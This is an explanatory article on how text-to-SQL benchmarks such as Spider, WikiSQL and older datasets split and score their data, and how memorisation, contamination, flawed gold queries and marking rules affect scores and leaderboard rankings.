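# Hidden test sets and held-out database schemas: what the Spider benchmark shows about trusting model rankings

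## How text-to-SQL benchmarks work and what they withhold

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard query language of relational databases. A reliable system lets people who don't know SQL query sales records, patient files or flight schedules. Work on such systems goes back to LUNAR in the early 1970s (Deng, Chen and Zhang, *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*, 2022). Researchers now compare them mainly through benchmarks, which consist of a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, a marking rule and usually a public leaderboard.

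Many later benchmarks build on *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. *Spider* tests systems on databases absent from the training data, and its test questions stayed private for years. These two precautions guard against different failures, and some failures can occur despite both.

### A schema, a question and two queries

A relational database keeps its contents in tables. Its schema is its structure: the tables, their columns and the links between them. Here is a small one, adapted from an example that Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, used to compare ways of marking:

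```
People(name, age, born_state)
State(state, area)
People.born_state refers to State.state
```

Suppose the People table holds four rows.

| name | age | born_state |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Moore | 34 | NY |
| Alice Chan | 35 | CA |
| Robert Diaz | 61 | CA |
| Gina Novak | 33 | GA |

Someone asks: "Which people called Alice are 34 or older?" The benchmark's annotators write the SQL query that they consider the correct answer, known as the gold query:

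```
SELECT name FROM People
WHERE age >= 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'
```

SELECT names the column to return, FROM the table, and WHERE the conditions; the percent signs stand for any other characters around "Alice". The result is Alice Moore and Alice Chan. Now suppose a system overlooks the age condition:

```
SELECT name FROM People
WHERE name LIKE '%Alice%'
```

This query is wrong, but it returns the same two names as the correct query because the only person under 34 in the table happens not to be named Alice. If the table also included a nine-year-old named Alice, the two queries would return different results.

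Most benchmark queries are more complex. Given a database schema and Spider's question "For each stadium, how many concerts are there?", a system has to find the column that links the concert table to the stadium table, then write a query that joins the two, groups the rows by stadium and counts them.

### Training, development and test sets

Benchmark designers divide their question-query pairs into three sets. Systems learn from the training set. Researchers use the development set, which is published with its labels, to check and tune their systems. The leaderboard shows scores on the test set. The designers may publish this set too, or they may keep it private and score systems themselves, which makes it a hidden test set.

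How a benchmark divides its data matters as much as whether it keeps the test set secret. A question split assigns question-query pairs individually, so the same query and the same database can appear in both training and test. In a query split, no SQL query appears in both, even with different names or values. A database split keeps all questions about a database together, so the system is tested on schemas that don't appear in training, called held-out schemas. Spider's main test uses a database split.

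### Ways of marking an answer

The crudest check compares the system's query with the gold query character by character, so it can reject a correct query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of language-model systems, gives an example in which a query for active employees in the sales department fails only because its two conditions are in a different order from the gold query's.

Exact set match, Spider's original metric, fixes that. It splits each query into clauses, treats each clause as an unordered set of parts, and counts the answer as correct when every set matches the same clause's set in the gold query. It still rejects a correct query that is structured differently, such as one that selects the maximum date where the gold query sorts the dates in descending order and takes the first. Spider's version also ignores values, so a system that wrote 43 instead of 34 in the example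 above would pass.

Execution accuracy is the share of queries that return the same result as the gold query when run. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) calls it the dominant approach. It accepts correct queries however they are written, but it can also accept a query that omits a required condition, such as a person's age, if the result happens to match on the test database.

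Test-suite accuracy, which Zhong and colleagues proposed, runs the predicted and gold queries on many generated databases and counts the prediction as right only if the results agree on all of them. To choose the databases, a program first writes variants of each gold query with one change each, so that `>=` becomes `>`, 34 becomes 33, Alice becomes Bob, or a condition is dropped. Spider's development queries got an average of 94 variants each. The program then fills the schema with random rows, mixing in the gold query's own values and values close to them, such as 35. It tries 1,000 such databases per schema and keeps each one where some variant's result differs from the gold query's for the first time, which leaves about 42 per query. The query without the age condition is one of these variants, so the suite would almost certainly catch it.

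No finite test suite can prove that two queries are equivalent, meaning that they return the same result on every possible database, and no algorithm can decide this for SQL in general. One variant that the test suite wrongly accepted selected dogs no older than the average, while the gold query selected dogs younger than the average. Only a dog of exactly average age distinguishes the two, and the random databases never contained one. Test-suite accuracy therefore still counts some wrong queries as correct, though far fewer than a run on one database does. Zhong and colleagues used it as the reference measure for 21 systems submitted to Spider. They found that execution on the single original database overestimated accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, and by 11 on the hardest questions. Exact set match mostly erred by rejecting correct queries, with a false negative rate of 2.6%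 on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system.

### Five threats to a score

Even with perfect marking, a system can score highly for reasons other than skill at the task. The oldest of these is memorising queries. Yu and colleagues point out that several early datasets had four to ten paraphrased questions for each SQL query. Splitting such a dataset by question puts paraphrases of the same question in both the training and test sets. If "List every Alice aged at least 34" is in the training set, a system can answer the question above by recognising the paraphrase and copying the stored query.

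Familiar schemas also help a system, but more subtly. A system trained on the People table learns that "how old" refers to `age` and "where from" to `born_state`. Those mappings help little on a database with a `date_of_birth` column and a numeric code for the home town. A query split does not reveal this weakness because its new test queries still use the same tables.

Repeated scoring on the same test set can cause adaptive overfitting even without shared material. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* gives the example of a researcher with 100 test items on which an existing method gets 68% and the researcher's own method gets 64%. The researcher then starts changing settings. Even if the changes make no real difference, each new run has roughly a one-in-six chance of beating 68% by luck, and ten independent runs would produce at least one apparent winner more than four times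 in five. The danger is smaller in practice because real runs of similar systems are not independent, but it is still why Cambridge advises using test data only once if possible.

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. Memorised queries come from the benchmark's own training set, which its designers can split properly, but contamination comes from the web pages on which companies train language models, which the designers do not control. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith.

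Some gold queries are also wrong. In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) built a tool that searches for a small database on which a system's query and the gold query give different results. They ran it on ten systems' answers to the development questions of BIRD, a later text-to-SQL benchmark. One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The annotator wrote a condition meaning roughly "the result is not '-' or '+-'". SQL treats the stray '+-' after OR as false, so the gold query excludes only the first value. On BIRD's database it returns the same date as a correct query, which hid the mistake. All ten systems wrote queries that disagreed with the gold query.

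That case was not isolated. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 36 questions on which all ten systems passed the official check but differed from the gold query under the search. They judged the gold query to be wrong in 31 of these, the question ambiguous in three, and the systems wrong in two. Keeping the gold queries secret does not fix such errors and, if anything, makes matters worse, because outsiders cannot inspect the queries.

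### What designers can withhold

Designers can split the data so that some material stays out of the benchmark's training set, or they can keep material from the public by not releasing it. The table lists these choices alongside the four threats that withholding can address.

| Withheld | Memorised queries | Familiar schemas | Adaptive overfitting | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from the training set (question split) | no | no | no | no |
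| Queries, from the training set (query split) | yes | no | no | no |
| Schemas, from the training set (database split) | mostly | yes | no | no |
| Gold queries, from the public | no | no | partly | partly |
| Questions and gold queries, from the public | no | no | partly | mostly |
| The whole test set with its databases, from the public | no | no | partly | yes, if the sources are private too |

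A database split is marked "mostly" because a query of the same shape can recur with other table names. Adaptive overfitting is marked only "partly" throughout the lower half because every submission to a hidden test set still receives a score. The owners can slow this overfitting by rationing scores. If only the gold queries are hidden, anyone can write answers to the public questions and train on those answers.

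The condition in the last cell matters because a held-out schema may still be familiar to a language model. Yu and colleagues took about 70 of Spider's databases from college courses, tutorial websites, online data files and textbooks, based about 40 on a public collection of data models, and built the remaining 90 from Wikipedia tables. A model could have seen a schema in one of those sources even if nobody leaked a test question.

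### Valid for which conclusion?

Whether any of this ruins a score depends on the conclusion drawn from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) borrows from educational testing the view that validity is a property of the inference, not the test. A measurement supports a conclusion only together with assumptions, and the measurement and assumptions must jointly imply the conclusion. A score of 80% on a question split can be good evidence that a system will handle further questions about the same database, but poor evidence that it will handle questions about a different one.

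The most modest inference from a test score is to the expected score on more questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for it: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Contamination and adaptive overfitting violate the first condition. For the third, the number of questions can overstate the sample size. Spider's development set has 1,034 questions but only 20 schemas, so the effective sample for a conclusion about new databases is much closer to 20. Wrong gold queries violate none of the three conditions, and a score marked against them would carry over to more questions from the same fallible annotators. They undermine the next inference, from agreement with the annotators to the ability to write correct SQL.

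Most people read a leaderboard for its order, though, and an order can survive bad scores. Write each system's observed score as its true score *t* plus some inflation *b*. System A, truly the better one, stays ahead of system B as long as

*t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub> > *b*<sub>B</sub> − *b*<sub>A</sub>.

If models A and B both gain eight points, the gap between them stays the same. If A's true score is 70 and B's is 66, and only B gains the eight points, B leads 74 to 70.

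One flaw in Spider's scoring barely changed the ranking of systems, while another changed it substantially. Zhong and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is based on every pair of systems and equals 1 when two rankings order all pairs alike. Execution on a single database inflated the scores of the 21 systems by 6.5 points, but fairly evenly, and the resulting ranking agreed with the test suite's at 0.98. The official script for exact set match had a bug that made it ignore the conditions joining one table to another. Its ranking agreed with the test suite's at 0.40, meaning about three pairs in ten were in the opposite order. Fixing the bug raised agreement to 0.91.

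The most direct evidence on contamination comes from outside text-to-SQL research. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares the scores of 47 public models on original test questions and on paraphrases, across four benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. A model that has memorised the wording should do worse on the paraphrases. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards (Spearman's coefficient, where 1 is full agreement) was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect cheating, since two models deliberately trained on the mathematics test questions fell 17 and 10 places on the paraphrased version.

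This is only partly reassuring, because the models are from the long-superseded Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 generation and none of the questions involve SQL. A correlation across 47 models of very different strength can also stay close to 1 when models with similar scores swap ranks, and the models at the top of a leaderboard usually have similar scores. In the BIRD comparison by Klopfenstein and colleagues, the leading system scored 71.32% and the runner-up 70.53%, a gap of 12 questions out of 1,533. Under the strictest version of their search, the leader dropped to fourth and the runner-up took first place. Many of the gold queries were faulty, so the new order is not clearly right either. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

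The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that the ranking of image-recognition models carried over from one dataset to another, while their accuracies did not. Language models may break this pattern, it explains, because each has trained on different and mostly unknown data. A weaker model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes to equalise this preparation by giving every model the same benchmark-specific training before the test. The resulting ranking shows how the models compare after that extra training, which is of limited use to someone who has to pick one as it stands.

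## Benchmarks before Spider: the same queries in training and test

Until 2018, most text-to-SQL datasets covered a single database. GeoQuery contains questions about US geography, ATIS contains questions that people asked a flight-booking system, Scholar covers academic papers, and Advising covers courses at the University of Michigan. A system trained on one of these datasets is tested on the same tables, so what the test measures depends on how researchers split the questions between training and test.

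Researchers usually split these datasets by question, so questions with the same gold query could appear in both the training and test sets. In *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback*, Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017) kept the standard GeoQuery split of 600 training and 280 test questions. For ATIS, they used 4,473 questions for training, 497 for development and 448 for testing. They split Scholar, which they had collected, into 600 training and 216 test questions.

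Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, measured how much this matters. The poster that Finegan-Dollak and colleagues made for the paper has a small example from GeoQuery. "How many people are there in Iowa?" is in the training set, and "How many people live in Utah?" is in the test set. With a variable in place of the state's name, both have the same gold query:

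```
SELECT population FROM state
WHERE state_name = "state_name0"
```

The table shows how common such repetition is. Queries that differ only in names and values count as one.

| Dataset | Questions | Distinct queries | Questions per query | Test questions answerable with a training query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 4,570 | 211 | 21.7 | 100% |
| Restaurants | 378 | 23 | 16.4 | 100% |
| ATIS | 5,280 | 947 | 5.6 | 69% |
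| Scholar | 817 | 193 | 4.2 | 84% |
| GeoQuery | 877 | 246 | 3.6 | 78% |
| Academic | 196 | 185 | 1.1 | 11% |

The last column is the score, under a question split, of an imaginary system that always picks the right query from the training set and fills in every name correctly. On Advising, this system would never need to write a new query. Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, made their own random split of Advising and also found no new queries in the test part.

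Advising is so repetitive because Finegan-Dollak and colleagues took questions from a department's Facebook page and from computer science students, collected paraphrases of each, and then swapped in random course names and numbers. "For next semester, who is teaching EECS 123?" could become "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" ATIS is repetitive because its users mostly wanted similar things from a flight-booking system.

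The Scholar results had already been a warning sign. Iyer and colleagues' neural system answered 67% of the test questions correctly, but they also tried a plain lookup, which finds the training question with the most similar wording and returns its query, and it scored 52.75%.

### Making a query split

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed splitting the data by query instead. They first had to determine when two queries are the same, which took a lot of cleaning.

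They began by rewriting all the SQL in one style, with columns, tables and conditions in alphabetical order and standard abbreviations for table names. Next they marked the variables. A program looked at every comparison in a query, such as `state_name = "iowa"`, where one side holds the value and the other gives its type. It then searched the question for the value, using dictionaries for cases like "American Airlines" and "2pm", which appear in queries as AA and 1400. Where the match was ambiguous, a person decided. Many of these cases were annotation errors, such as a question about papers from 2015 whose gold query had no date condition.

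Even then, some equivalent questions still had different SQL. The team manually found 141 groups of such duplicates in ATIS, affecting 380 queries, and 60 groups in Scholar, affecting 152. They used one query per group in their experiments. Otherwise, two versions of the same query could have ended up on opposite sides of the new split, defeating its purpose.

The split groups queries that are identical once names and values are replaced, then randomly assigns each group, with all its questions, to training, development or test. Two queries that differ only in whether they name Iowa or Utah therefore always end up in the same set.

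This tests whether a system can recombine what it has learned. Suppose some training questions ask which courses a certain professor teaches, and others ask which courses take place on Fridays. A system that has learned from both kinds should also be able to list that professor's Friday courses, but a question split may not test whether it can.

A query split can still put queries of the same shape in both training and test, because it counts two queries as different if they name different tables or columns. In GeoQuery, looking up the cities in Alabama and looking up the rivers that cross Florida are different queries, but both select one column from one table under one condition. GeoQuery's 246 queries have only 98 such shapes, so many shapes in its test set also occur in training.

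### A baseline that can only reuse training queries

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues tested how far reuse alone gets a system by building one that can only fill in templates taken from the training queries. A program turns every training query into a template with typed slots for names and values. A recurrent neural network then reads the question in both directions and labels each word as either unused or the filler for a slot such as `city1`. A small second network takes the first network's states at the two ends of the question and picks one stored template. The system outputs that template with the labelled words in its slots.

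They compared it with five systems that write SQL piece by piece. Three are variants of a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads the question and produces the query one token at a time. The first variant is plain, the second adds attention, which lets the network weigh the words of the question at each step, and the third can also copy words from the question. The fourth system, by Dong and Lapata, builds the query as a tree, and the fifth, by Iyer and colleagues, adds automatic paraphrases to its training data. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold query exactly.

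Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent under the question split, then under the query split.

| System | Advising | ATIS | GeoQuery | Scholar | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template baseline | 80 / 0 | 46 / 0 | 57 / 0 | 52 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Plain sequence-to-sequence | 6 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 27 / 7 | 19 / 0 | 6 / 7 |
| With attention | 29 / 0 | 46 / 18 | 63 / 21 | 33 / 0 | 71 / 64 |
| With attention and copying | 70 / 0 | 51 / 32 | 71 / 20 | 59 / 5 | 81 / 74 |
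| Dong and Lapata | 46 / 2 | 46 / 23 | 62 / 31 | 44 / 6 | 63 / 54 |
| Iyer and colleagues | 41 / 1 | 45 / 17 | 66 / 40 | 44 / 3 | 76 / 70 |

The baseline always scores zero under the query split because the query it needs is never on its list. Its scores under the question split are more informative. On Advising it beat every other system by at least ten points, so a program that cannot write new queries would have ranked first on a leaderboard for that dataset.

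The other systems could have written new queries, but on Advising they hardly ever did. The copying model fell from 70% under the question split to 0% under the query split. In a breakdown of its errors on 705 test questions from the query split, 675 of its answers matched another query in the dataset apart from the names. The results on Restaurants were similar. All systems except the baseline and the plain network scored 100% under the question split, and none scored above 11% under the query split.

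Trouble with names does not explain the drop. In a second round, the researchers replaced all names with variables before the systems saw the questions. The attention model's score rose from 29% to 88% on Advising's question split but stayed at 0% on the query split.

### Did the order of the systems change?

On GeoQuery, the ranking of systems changed with the split. The copying model led under the question split with 71%, ahead of Iyer and colleagues' system with 66%. Under the query split, Iyer and colleagues' system led with 40%, and the copying model came fourth with 20%. The rank correlation between the two orders, excluding the baseline, is 0.3.

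That correlation could easily change because it rests on only five systems, and the original lead of five points amounts to about 14 questions out of 280, which could be luck. The paper's figures for the copying model also seem inconsistent. Its error breakdown lists 56 correct answers out of 182 on GeoQuery's query split, which is 31%, not the 20% given as the model's accuracy. Iyer and colleagues' system leads with either figure, but at 31% the copying model would tie for second place and the correlation would rise to about 0.7.

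Rankings changed much less on ATIS. The copying model came first under both splits, and the systems behind it scored 45% or 46% under the question split, too close for their order to mean much. On Advising, the query split gives no usable ranking because all scores lie between 0% and 2%.

The evidence that the split changes the ranking comes mainly from the baseline, plus one suggestive reversal on GeoQuery. The baseline is strong evidence because it had an advantage that counts fully under one split and not at all under the other, and such uneven inflation of scores can reverse a ranking.

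The ranking of the datasets also changed. Among the five larger and more repetitive datasets, ATIS had the lowest top score under the question split but the second highest under the query split, after GeoQuery. Anyone who had used the question-split scores to decide which domain most needed work would have chosen the wrong one.

### Where the split made little difference

On Academic, a small dataset about a search engine for research papers, the copying model fell only from 81% on the question split to 74% on the query split. Part of the reason is that Academic has 185 distinct queries for 196 questions, so a question split of it is already close to a query split. The template baseline scored 0% on both.

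This explains why the two scores are similar, but not why both are high. Queries repeat almost as rarely in IMDB and Yelp, but the copying model scored only 9% and 4% on them under the query split. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues removed the repetition from Advising, ATIS, GeoQuery and Restaurants by keeping just one question per query, accuracy under the query split stayed the same or fell.

They suspect that the parts of Academic's questions are easy to recombine. Its makers listed every query that the site's search page could express and wrote a sentence for each. All the questions start with "return me", followed by the wanted field and sometimes conditions. A system that has seen "the papers by" an author and "the papers on" a journal has most of what it needs for a question with both.

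The other exception involves versions of GeoQuery and ATIS that use logical forms instead of SQL. Logical forms are an older notation that follows the wording of the question more closely. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues retrained a well-known parser by Jia and Liang on these versions and found that changing the split had only a limited effect. Their explanation is that the closer match to the wording pushes a model to learn how the parts combine.

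Some of the easier result may instead come from more leakage between training and test data, which would also fit their examples. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" share one SQL query but have two different logical forms. A split by logical form can put one question in training and the other in test, even though their answers are almost the same.

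Later work supports the view that the notation matters but doesn't settle why. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) tested T5, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. On GeoQuery, with answers in a functional notation instead of SQL, the smaller version scored 91.1% under a random split and 87.0% when all the test templates were new. On Spider's questions, with answers in SQL and the same databases in training and test, the same change of split lowered its score from 82.0% to 59.3%. About 30% of the test questions in Spider's new-template split needed an element, such as a column name, that never appeared in the training queries. Accuracy on the remaining questions was still only 61.6%, so unfamiliar names account for little of the drop.

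### What a question split is good for

Yu and colleagues, who introduced Spider later the same year, called the old scores "artificially inflated". Finegan-Dollak and colleagues were milder, arguing that if a dataset covers everything users will want to know about a domain, a question split is a reasonable test of whether a system can still handle a request when someone words it differently. They recommended reporting both splits.

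Reworded questions are difficult even when the query is familiar. The baseline got only 57% on GeoQuery, although 78% of the test questions had their query in the training set, so it often failed on queries it had already seen. *GLARE* (2026), which describes an interface for querying explanations of machine-learning models, gives a clearer example. The interface's text-to-SQL model was trained on program-generated questions. It got every query right when a test chained familiar filters in a new way. When the query was known, it got only 12% right with informally worded questions and none with double negations. A query split on its own could miss this weakness if the test questions were worded like the training ones.

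This defence depends on users repeatedly asking for the same queries. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (Li, Mimno and Jo, 2026) reduces 20,489 queries on 376 databases to templates by removing all names and values, including table and column names. 605 templates, 13% of the total, covered 70% of the queries, which favours a test with repeated queries. But over half of the sample comes from Spider, and a language model wrote another tenth, so the figures describe benchmark questions more than the habits of real users. The other 30% of the queries also need nearly 4,000 further templates, and a system that can only reuse what it has seen would keep failing on those.

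### After the query split

Oren and colleagues repeated the comparison on Advising, ATIS, GeoQuery and Scholar, this time with training and test sets of similar size under both splits. A standard sequence-to-sequence network averaged 74.9% under the random split and 10.8% under the query split. They then tried several remedies, including word representations from a pretrained language model and extra training on matching words in the question to parts of the query. The best combination raised the query-split average to 25.4%. It scored 72.0% under the random split, slightly below the unmodified network, so the improvement would not have shown up there.

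The wrong answers also reused templates from the training set less often. On the query split's development questions, 75.7% of the standard network's wrong answers used such a template, compared with 40.5% for the variant that combined pretrained representations with a record of which words the network had already used.

Language models have since made new queries much less of an obstacle. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) used a corrected version of Spider to compare accuracy on new query templates for familiar databases with accuracy on entirely new databases. A system based on GPT-4 scored 86.0% execution accuracy on the new templates and 76.5% on the new databases. A fully fine-tuned Llama 3 with eight billion parameters did better on the new databases, scoring 73.1% there and 69.7% on the new templates, so neither test is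 harder for every system.

Contamination may have raised these figures. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the query split on the older datasets for the same reason as its inventors. But they pointed out in *Battle of the Large Language Models* that those datasets and Spider are freely available on GitHub, so a model may already have been trained on them.

### WikiSQL: new tables, simple queries

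All the datasets above test a system on a database that was also used in training. In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) introduced WikiSQL, which has 80,654 questions about 24,241 Wikipedia tables. They randomly assigned each table, with its questions, to training, development or test, so the test tables do not appear in training. A system therefore receives the column names with each question and has to work out which ones the question refers to.

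One table lists players drafted by Canadian football teams, and the question is "How many CFL teams are from York College?" The system has to count the entries in the column "CFL Team" where the column "College" is "York". The split keeps other questions about this table out of the training set, but two Wikipedia tables with the same headings can still be divided between the training and test sets.

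The method that made WikiSQL so large also kept its queries simple. A program generated random queries and turned each into a clumsy question. Crowd workers rephrased the question, and two more checked that the meaning had not changed. The program's queries all had the same basic form: select one column, perhaps apply a count or a maximum, and add conditions. Each question used a single table, so no query needed a join, and Yu and colleagues counted no grouping, sorting or nested queries in the dataset. ATIS has 315 nested queries, with a fifteenth as many questions.

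This makes WikiSQL nearly the reverse of a query split. Almost every query in it is unique when table and column names are counted, with 77,840 distinct queries. Without those names, there are only 488 query shapes, and more than half of the questions share one, which selects a column where another column has a given value. Designers can build that form into a system. Seq2SQL, the model that came with the dataset, has one component for the count or maximum, one for the column and one for the conditions. It reached an execution accuracy of 59.4%, against 35.9% for an earlier general-purpose parser that had to produce the whole query.

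A high score on WikiSQL was evidence that a system could match questions to unfamiliar column names, but not that it could handle joins. Spider's database split later combined unseen schemas with complex queries.

WikiSQL's download also included the test questions and their gold queries. Researchers who submitted a result to the leaderboard acknowledged that they had tuned on the development set and run the test only once, according to the copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, but the organisers had no way to check this.

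## How Spider divided its data by database

To combine unseen schemas with complex queries, Yu and colleagues needed many databases that each had several linked tables. Companies and universities often use such databases but rarely publish them.

### Assembling 200 databases

Eleven computer science students, all native English speakers, spent about 1,000 hours on Spider, including the time they took to prepare databases and check each other's work. That is about six minutes for each of its 10,181 questions.

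About 70 of Spider's databases came from teaching materials and online data files, and about 40 came from DatabaseAnswers, a website with over 1,000 data models, which are schemas without data. The team converted the DatabaseAnswers schemas to SQLite, a widely used database format, filled them with rows from an online data generator, and then corrected important fields by hand so that the contents looked natural.

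To build the remaining 90 databases, the team took about 500 Wikipedia tables from WikiSQL, grouped related ones and added links between them. Sometimes this required an extra table only to connect two others. The data is real, but the students designed the structure.

Spider's WikiSQL tables come from that dataset's development and test parts, which should have made them new to systems trained on WikiSQL. This probably worked only in part. *Bridging Textual and Tabular Data for Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (2020) reports that only 49.6% of WikiSQL's development tables and 45.1% of its test tables are absent from the training part. The repeats are presumably separate Wikipedia tables with the same layout. Spider's split has the same potential weakness, since separate databases can still look much alike.

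The finished databases have an average of 5.1 tables, 27.6 columns and 8.8 foreign keys. A foreign key is a column that points to another table, as `born_state` did in the People example. The databases cover 138 domains, such as colleges, clubs, TV shows and government.

### Writing and checking the questions

Eight students who knew SQL well wrote the questions and gold queries, 20 to 50 for each database. They worked in a web tool that displayed the tables and ran their queries. Unlike WikiSQL's makers, they used no templates or scripts.

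Together, the queries for each database had to use every table at least once and cover all the common parts of SQL, including joins, grouping, sorting and nested queries. As a result, Spider has 844 nested queries and 1,491 queries with grouping.

Many questions can be answered by several correct queries with different structures. The annotators followed a protocol for choosing among these structures, because inconsistent gold queries would make it harder for systems to learn. The protocol also made exact set match a fairer metric, since that metric rejects correct queries whose structure differs from the gold query's.

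The questions had to be clear enough to have one answer. "What is the most popular class at University X?" was not allowed, because popularity could mean ratings or enrolment. The acceptable version asks for the name of the class that the largest number of students are taking. Specifying the name also makes clear that a system should not return the class's ID number.

A different annotator then checked each database's questions and queries. Native speakers corrected the English and compared each question with its query. Annotators also added paraphrases of some questions. The most experienced annotator made the final decisions, and a script ran every query to confirm that it worked.

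Yu and colleagues corrected the development and test sets in June 2020, changing about 4% of the development examples, according to the changelog in the project's code repository. Some of these changes fixed errors, while others only made the labels consistent.

### The split in numbers

Yu and colleagues kept all questions about any one database in the same part of the dataset. They also added 1,659 questions from six older datasets (Restaurants, GeoQuery, Scholar, Academic, IMDB and Yelp) to the training set, choosing questions that fitted their annotation rules.

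| Part | New databases | New questions | Older databases | Older questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 140 | 7,000 | 6 | 1,659 | 8,659 |
| Development | 20 | 1,034 | 0 | 0 | 1,034 |
| Test | 40 | 2,147 | 0 | 0 | 2,147 |
| Total | 200 | 10,181 | 6 | 1,659 | 11,840 |

This is why some papers describe Spider as having 200 databases and others 206. *CodeS* (2024), which introduced a family of language models for text-to-SQL, gives the same breakdown of the training set.

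The six older databases make up 4% of the training databases but supply 19% of the training questions. Suhr, Chang and colleagues did not train on them in *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing* (2020) because they wanted to test their system on those same datasets. Two systems with Spider scores may therefore have been trained on different data.

### Five systems under two splits

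To measure the effect of the database split, Yu and colleagues also made a question split, which they call an example split, with parts of the same size. They trained and tested five systems under both splits.

Three of the systems were sequence-to-sequence networks like those Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had tested: one plain, one with attention, and one with attention and copying. The other two, SQLNet and TypeSQL, fill the slots of a fixed query outline. Both were designed for WikiSQL, so the team extended them to handle grouping and sorting. All five received a list of column names and could choose only columns from the database the question was about.

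The table gives exact set match on the test set, in per cent.

| System | Question split | Database split | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeSQL | 33.0 | 8.2 | 24.8 |
| SQLNet | 18.3 | 12.4 | 5.9 |
| With attention | 15.9 | 4.8 | 11.1 |
| With attention and copying | 14.1 | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| Plain sequence-to-sequence | 9.4 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

TypeSQL scored 14.7 points higher than SQLNet under the question split but 4.2 points lower under the database split. Someone choosing between them for use on new databases would have picked the worse system by relying on the question-split scores.

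The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.8, but the coefficient gives no extra weight to first place, the place most people care about. The attention and copying models also swapped places, though they were only about 11 questions apart under the database split, a gap that could be due to chance.

SQLNet's lead under the database split looks more reliable. It is about 90 of the 2,147 test questions. These questions cover only 40 databases, so the effective sample is smaller than 2,147, but SQLNet also led on the 20 development databases, by 10.9% to 8.0%.

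The exact scores are less certain than the order. The abstract by Yu and colleagues in the conference proceedings gives 9.7% as the best result under the database split. A revised version gives 14.3% in its abstract but 12.4% in its results table, and the official leaderboard also lists 12.4%. A change to the marking script probably explains part of the difference. On 25 October 2018 the team made the script check the table in queries that count rows, and updated all the baseline results. The best score varied by more than SQLNet's lead over TypeSQL, so comparing scores from different versions of the paper would be a mistake.

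### Why TypeSQL lost the most

TypeSQL was the only one of the five systems that used the contents of the database. It searches the database for words from the question and labels them with the name of the column where it finds them. If a question mentions York College and the database has that value in a column called "College", TypeSQL labels those words "College". During training, it learns how such labels relate to the right query. On a new database, many of the labels are column names that were not in the training data.

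Yu and colleagues attribute TypeSQL's fall to this use of column names. They did not test the explanation by removing the labels, but their scores for separate parts of the query allow a partial check. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a system misses a correct part or adds a wrong one. "Keywords" covers SQL's own words and operators, but not column names.

| Part of the query | TypeSQL, question split | TypeSQL, database split | SQLNet, question split | SQLNet, database split |
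|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 77.3 | 36.4 | 59.8 | 44.5 |
| WHERE | 52.4 | 16.0 | 32.9 | 19.8 |
| GROUP BY | 47.0 | 17.2 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| ORDER BY | 67.5 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 48.8 |
| Keywords | 78.4 | 66.2 | 76.1 | 64.0 |

Even on new databases, TypeSQL stayed slightly ahead of SQLNet on keywords, which depend on recognizing that a question calls for operations such as grouping or sorting. It fell behind on every part that requires choosing columns, most of all in the SELECT and GROUP BY clauses. Choosing columns was also the most common source of error for the other systems.

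### What the experiment cannot separate

The two test sets contain different questions. The database split takes its test questions from 40 databases, while the question split draws on all 206. The question split's three parts also add up to 11,840, so its test set should include about 300 questions from the older datasets. TypeSQL's loss of 24.8 points therefore does not isolate the effect of an unfamiliar schema.

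However, a harder mix of questions doesn't explain the loss. Yu and colleagues graded the queries into four levels of difficulty, mainly by how many parts they have. TypeSQL's score fell from 38.4% to 7.6% on medium queries, from 24.1% to 3.8% on hard ones and from 14.4% to 0.8% on the hardest. A harder mix probably doesn't explain the change of leader either, because all five systems answered the same questions within each split.

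Repeated queries are a more serious complication. Spider has 10,181 questions but only 5,693 distinct queries, partly because annotators added paraphrases. If no query had more than two questions, about 88% of the questions would share a query with another question. A random split would then put that other question in the training set for nearly two-thirds of the test questions. So the question split helped the systems through both familiar schemas and queries they could have memorised, and the database split removed both advantages.

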